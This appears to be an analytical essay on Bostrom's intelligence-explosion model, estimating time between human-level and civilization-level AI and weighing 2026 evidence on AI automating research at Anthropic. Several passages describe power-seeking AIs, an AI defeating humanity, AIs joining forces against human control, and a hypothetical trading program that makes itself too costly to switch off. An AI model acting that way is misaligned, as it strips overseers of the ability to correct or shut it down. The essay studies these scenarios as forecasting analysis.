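In Box 4 (page 75), Bostrom says that a single project sometimes has more relevant capability than the rest of the world combined. His example is the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. He grants that most projects have only a small fraction of the world's relevant capability. But he argues that even such a project may put more effort into its own system than the rest of the world does, because most outside researchers are working on something else.

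The Manhattan Project shows that one project can outdo the rest of the world in a particular field. But it was a vast wartime government programme, so it hardly answers Hanson's doubt about projects that begin with few resources. Bostrom's other point is sound, but it explains only why a project would do the most to improve its own machine. Rivals would be just as focused on improving theirs. Grace accepts that a promising project would attract more effort, but notes that projects do so all the time without coming to rival the whole world.

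The AI developers of late 2026 look more like Hanson's picture than like a lone project pulling away. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution (described by AGI Society) and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Alpöge and Claude (reported by Williams) came about two months apart. Neither company has left the other behind, let alone the rest of the world.

This is only weak evidence about a takeoff, because Bostrom's argument concerns what happens above the human baseline, and the best systems are probably still somewhere around it. A two-month lead means little while progress takes years, but it could be decisive if the rest of the progress took days. Still, the close race makes it less likely that one project will enter the takeoff with a long lead.

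### Matching humanity and defeating it

An AI that was better at thinking than all of humanity combined would not automatically have power over humanity. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier (2025) writes that in Yudkowsky's worldview an intelligence explosion ends with a single AI that "exceeds all humans, collectively, in all mental abilities". Such an AI would be above the civilization baseline however those abilities were weighted. Collier adds that most AI safety researchers are much less convinced that a single AI will rapidly gain the ability to defeat all of humanity combined. Whether an AI could defeat humanity would depend on what it controlled, how early people noticed and what other AIs were doing.

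Even *AI 2027*, which Collier calls a relatively extreme scenario, predicts several competing AIs that become more capable and more power-seeking over years. People would have many chances to catch them and take precautions. In that case, several machines might pass the 2014 civilization baseline without any one being able to defeat the others.

Collier argues that the difference matters for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier traces this proposal partly to their belief that the danger will come from one superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. But rival AIs would be a safeguard only if they didn't join forces, and even if they kept each other in check, people might not remain in charge.

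Bostrom uses a different comparison when he discusses power in chapter 6. He lists six cognitive "superpowers", including strategizing, hacking and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. This includes humanity at the time and its other machines, so a system could pass the fixed civilization baseline and still have no superpowers.

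The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the post quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the spectacular power that humans gained from a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might therefore be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse.

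Participants in the reading group tested the point with the example of a machine that only trades shares. One feared that it could collect trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous influence. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets and make buyers sign on paper in person before it tolerated this. A third, in the discussion of chapter 4, imagined a trading program that had arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful financial firms. Those firms would have a strong reason to keep it running, although it could only trade and would fall far below even the human baseline.

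## What sets the time between the two baselines

How long a machine takes to get from one person's level to the level of all humanity depends on how fast it improves along the way. Bostrom's equation for this, on page 65, sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence costs. In the symbols of Box 4, on pages 75 to 77:

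dI/dt = O / R

Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" because putting numbers into it would require first deciding how to measure intelligence, effort and difficulty. It still shows that a takeoff could be fast because the system is easy to improve, or because the effort going into improving it grows faster than the difficulty. The difficulty can also rise and then fall. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder, and gets easier again near the end.

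### The crossover

The effort comes from the system itself, from the project building it and from the rest of the world. At the crossover, the system begins to supply more than the other two together:

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

The world's share includes only outside work that reaches the system, such as published research or better chips that the project can buy, so a rival's secret discovery does not count. Bostrom says in an endnote that the crossover may be gradual, with the system overtaking its human researchers at one development task after another.

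Before the crossover, making the machine smarter adds little to the total effort to improve it, but afterwards each gain in capability adds substantially to the effort behind the next one. In Bostrom's simplest example, the machine does all the work of improving itself, applies its whole intelligence to that work and stays equally hard to improve, so its capability grows exponentially.

If the civilization baseline were, for illustration, a million times the human baseline, such a machine would need about 20 doublings to get from one to the other. That would take twenty years at one doubling a year, but under a minute at one every two seconds. Bostrom thinks doublings could take seconds if the gains came from better algorithms or an overhang. So we can't tell whether the takeoff is slow or fast just from knowing that growth is exponential.

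### Eighteen months or twenty-eight years

In Bostrom's second example, people supply a constant effort and the machine's capability doubles every 18 months. He considers this roughly in line with Moore's law, the historical growth in computing power per dollar, combined with advances in software. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capability as the last for the same effort, so the cost of a unit keeps halving. Recalcitrance therefore falls as 1/I. Now the machine adds its own intelligence to the work. If c is the constant outside effort, the equation becomes:

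dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c, so the total effort is double what people supply and the machine improves at twice its old pace. The next three doublings take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. In the model, capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom doesn't expect it to become infinite, because the machine would reach physical limits first.

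He does not put the two baselines into this model, but it is easy to do. Let H and C be the human and civilization baselines, each expressed as a multiple of the machine's capability at the crossover. Integrating the equation from H to C gives the months between them:

(18 / ln 2) × ln[C(1 + H) / (H(1 + C))]

| Where the crossover falls | Time if C is 1,000,000 times H | Time if C is 1,000 times H |
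|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the human baseline | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| At the human baseline | 18 months | 18 months |
| Ten times the human baseline | 5.2 years | 5.2 years |
| Midway between the baselines, on a log scale | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| At the civilization baseline | 28 years | 13 years |

Every row uses the same equation for the machine and the same amount of human effort. Moving the crossover from the human baseline to the civilization baseline is enough to turn a moderate takeoff into a slow one, so the baselines alone do not determine the speed of the takeoff.

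If the crossover comes early, shrinking the gap between the baselines from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand makes almost no difference to the time between them, because the machine covers the upper part of the gap in days or hours. The difficulty of measuring humanity's capability is therefore a serious problem for the estimate only if the crossover comes late.

Bostrom places the crossover somewhere within the takeoff, which rules out the first row. On his figures, a machine would therefore need at least about 18 months to cross either gap. A takeoff lasting hours or days would require something more, such as a large overhang or a much shorter initial doubling time.

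### Whether improvement gets cheaper

All these durations assume that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom has misread the history behind this assumption, because the doublings under Moore's law did not come from constant effort. Chipmakers sustained them between 1971 and 2014 only by adding labour and money, while research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. Bostrom partly concedes this in an endnote, where he says that Moore's law would look slower after allowing for the growth in inputs, but that an 18-month doubling may be plausible once software is included.

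Thorstad's figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to if we count capability in transistors. At one doubling every two years, the number on a chip grew about three-million-fold in those 43 years. By the end, eighteen times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor fell about 165,000-fold. The effort per doubling rose, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense still fell, though somewhat less steeply than 1/I, and growth in his model would still run away.

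Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence does not grow as fast as hardware improves. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If those scores measure intelligence, capability was never doubling every 18 months, and each further point took more effort than the last. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten. Much of this dispute is therefore about units, since the same gains are linear in rating points and exponential in odds.

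*Don't Fear the Reaper* calculates that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the smarter machine's extra effort, and intelligence grows linearly. If the first doubling took a day, a millionfold gain would take more than 2,700 years. Bostrom discusses rising recalcitrance on page 66, although the paper says he never mentions it. But his argument for a fast or moderate takeoff covers only cases where recalcitrance falls, stays level or rises slightly.

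In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader wrote that standard growth models can produce runaway growth even when ideas keep getting harder to find. This requires that AI can do most jobs and that its output pays for more AI. According to another comment, Thorstad offers diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a proof. That seems fair, but how quickly returns diminish is still an open question, and neither side can settle it from transistor counts.

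### Getting as far as the crossover

Katja Grace's reconstruction in *Superintelligence 6* shows how much Bostrom's conclusion depends on the period before the crossover. When a machine reaches the human level, people put more effort into improving it and recalcitrance probably stays the same or falls, so the ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays high. Either this ratio alone produces explosive growth, or the crossover is already close. In either case, the machine reaches the crossover within minutes to years. After that, its own effort increases with its capability and recalcitrance does not rise much, so it becomes superintelligent, again within minutes to years.

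Grace thinks the most controversial step is the claim that growth before the crossover is explosive or the crossover is close. It is also the weakest step, because more effort does not guarantee much faster progress. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of progress.

Reaching the human level does not by itself put a machine near the crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of their working time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Google's products would noticeably speed up their own improvement only if they did a large part of its employees' work. A machine with an ordinary adult's abilities might likewise add little to a laboratory full of specialists, unless the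 laboratory could run many copies.

The crossover also comes later if outside effort to improve the machine grows. If that effort doubled as often as the machine's capability did, the machine would never reach the crossover. But it would reach the civilization baseline sooner, because the extra effort also improves the machine.

A late crossover matters more for rivalry between projects. In chapter 5, Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts one year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover. Hanson doubts that one project could out-innovate everybody else, and Bostrom's scenario goes further than that, since the leader starts only six months ahead.

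### Evidence from inside a laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research and development that AI was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

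IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated they were. To "lead" a task, Claude must do most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

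The index measures a share of the work, while Bostrom weights effort by its quality, so a reading of 50% would not mark the crossover. Claude might lead the quarter of the work that matters most, or the quarter that any competent engineer could do. People also contribute to the tasks that Claude leads, and the index leaves out the chipmakers and outside researchers whose work the company uses. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and one tenth can't be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times faster.

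Choosing what to try next may be part of that difficult tenth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

The speed of progress is a better guide than the share of work, because in Box 4 the total effort at the crossover is double what people supply. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

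METR then published a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

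These numbers allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's condition. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI contributed 0.8 and everything else 1.2, short of the crossover. If the pace rose to 2.9 with the same 80%, AI contributed 1.52 and everything else 1.38, just past the crossover. At 1.1, AI's contribution is far short of it. The comparison understates AI's contribution if AI was already helping at the earlier pace. It also assumes that contributions add up, although an assistant that doubles a researcher's output may achieve little without the researcher.

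Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reaches a similar figure from the amount of code merged by Anthropic's contributors. They merged eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

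Bostrom also requires the system to dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement", and Claude does not make its own chips. The crossover had probably not happened by late 2026, when the best machines were still somewhere around the human baseline, but it no longer looks remote. If it comes soon, it will fall near the top of the table, where the durations are short.

### Waiting for training runs and factories

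In Box 4, the machine turns greater intelligence into further improvements without delay. A real system has to wait for someone or something to train its successor. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example from physics of how much a delay can matter. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

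Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the delays in three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software for AI, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though smaller refinements take less. Bringing a new chip design into production and making enough chips to be useful takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

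A three-month delay would make the durations in Box 4 much longer. By the third doubling after the crossover, improvements in the model already come faster than one training run allows. If every doubling from then on took three months, a machine that crossed over at the human baseline would take five and a half years to improve a millionfold, instead of 18 months. But a single run might bring several doublings, and AI might learn to shorten the runs.

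A feedback loop speeds up only if doubling its input more than doubles its output. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of meeting this condition by itself, the chip-design loop 65% and the chip-production loop 80%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, automating all the research would produce a burst of progress that then faded. A slower takeoff could still follow once AI was also designing and building the chips.

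### Forecasts and other yardsticks

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

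These are mainly forecasts of dates. Patel's forecast suggests an interval of about two years between matching the best AI researchers and matching the best experts at everything. Both points are above the level of an ordinary adult, but they could be well below that of humanity combined, since a single machine as good as the best surgeon, lawyer and physicist might still do far less than all of humanity. Patel and Erdil could agree about the time between Bostrom's baselines and disagree only about when that period starts.

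In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano used world output instead of intelligence to define a slow takeoff. He called a takeoff slow if output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would require much faster growth. Economists can check afterwards whether output doubled in this order, but a company could keep a machine above the civilization baseline inside its laboratory for months with little effect on output.

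Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures how long the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by economic value, takes to rise from 20% to 100%. Anthropic's 26% is not comparable to these percentages because it covers one company's research and includes work that people supervise. Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins, or somewhat above it, because an AI that could do every cognitive task would match an ordinary adult however the tasks are weighted. Even if takeoff were short by Davidson's measure, the time from there to the civilization baseline could be short or long.

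Output could lag behind capability even if nobody kept the machines secret. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. A hospital that bought an excellent diagnostic system would still need time to decide who answers for its mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade its insurers.
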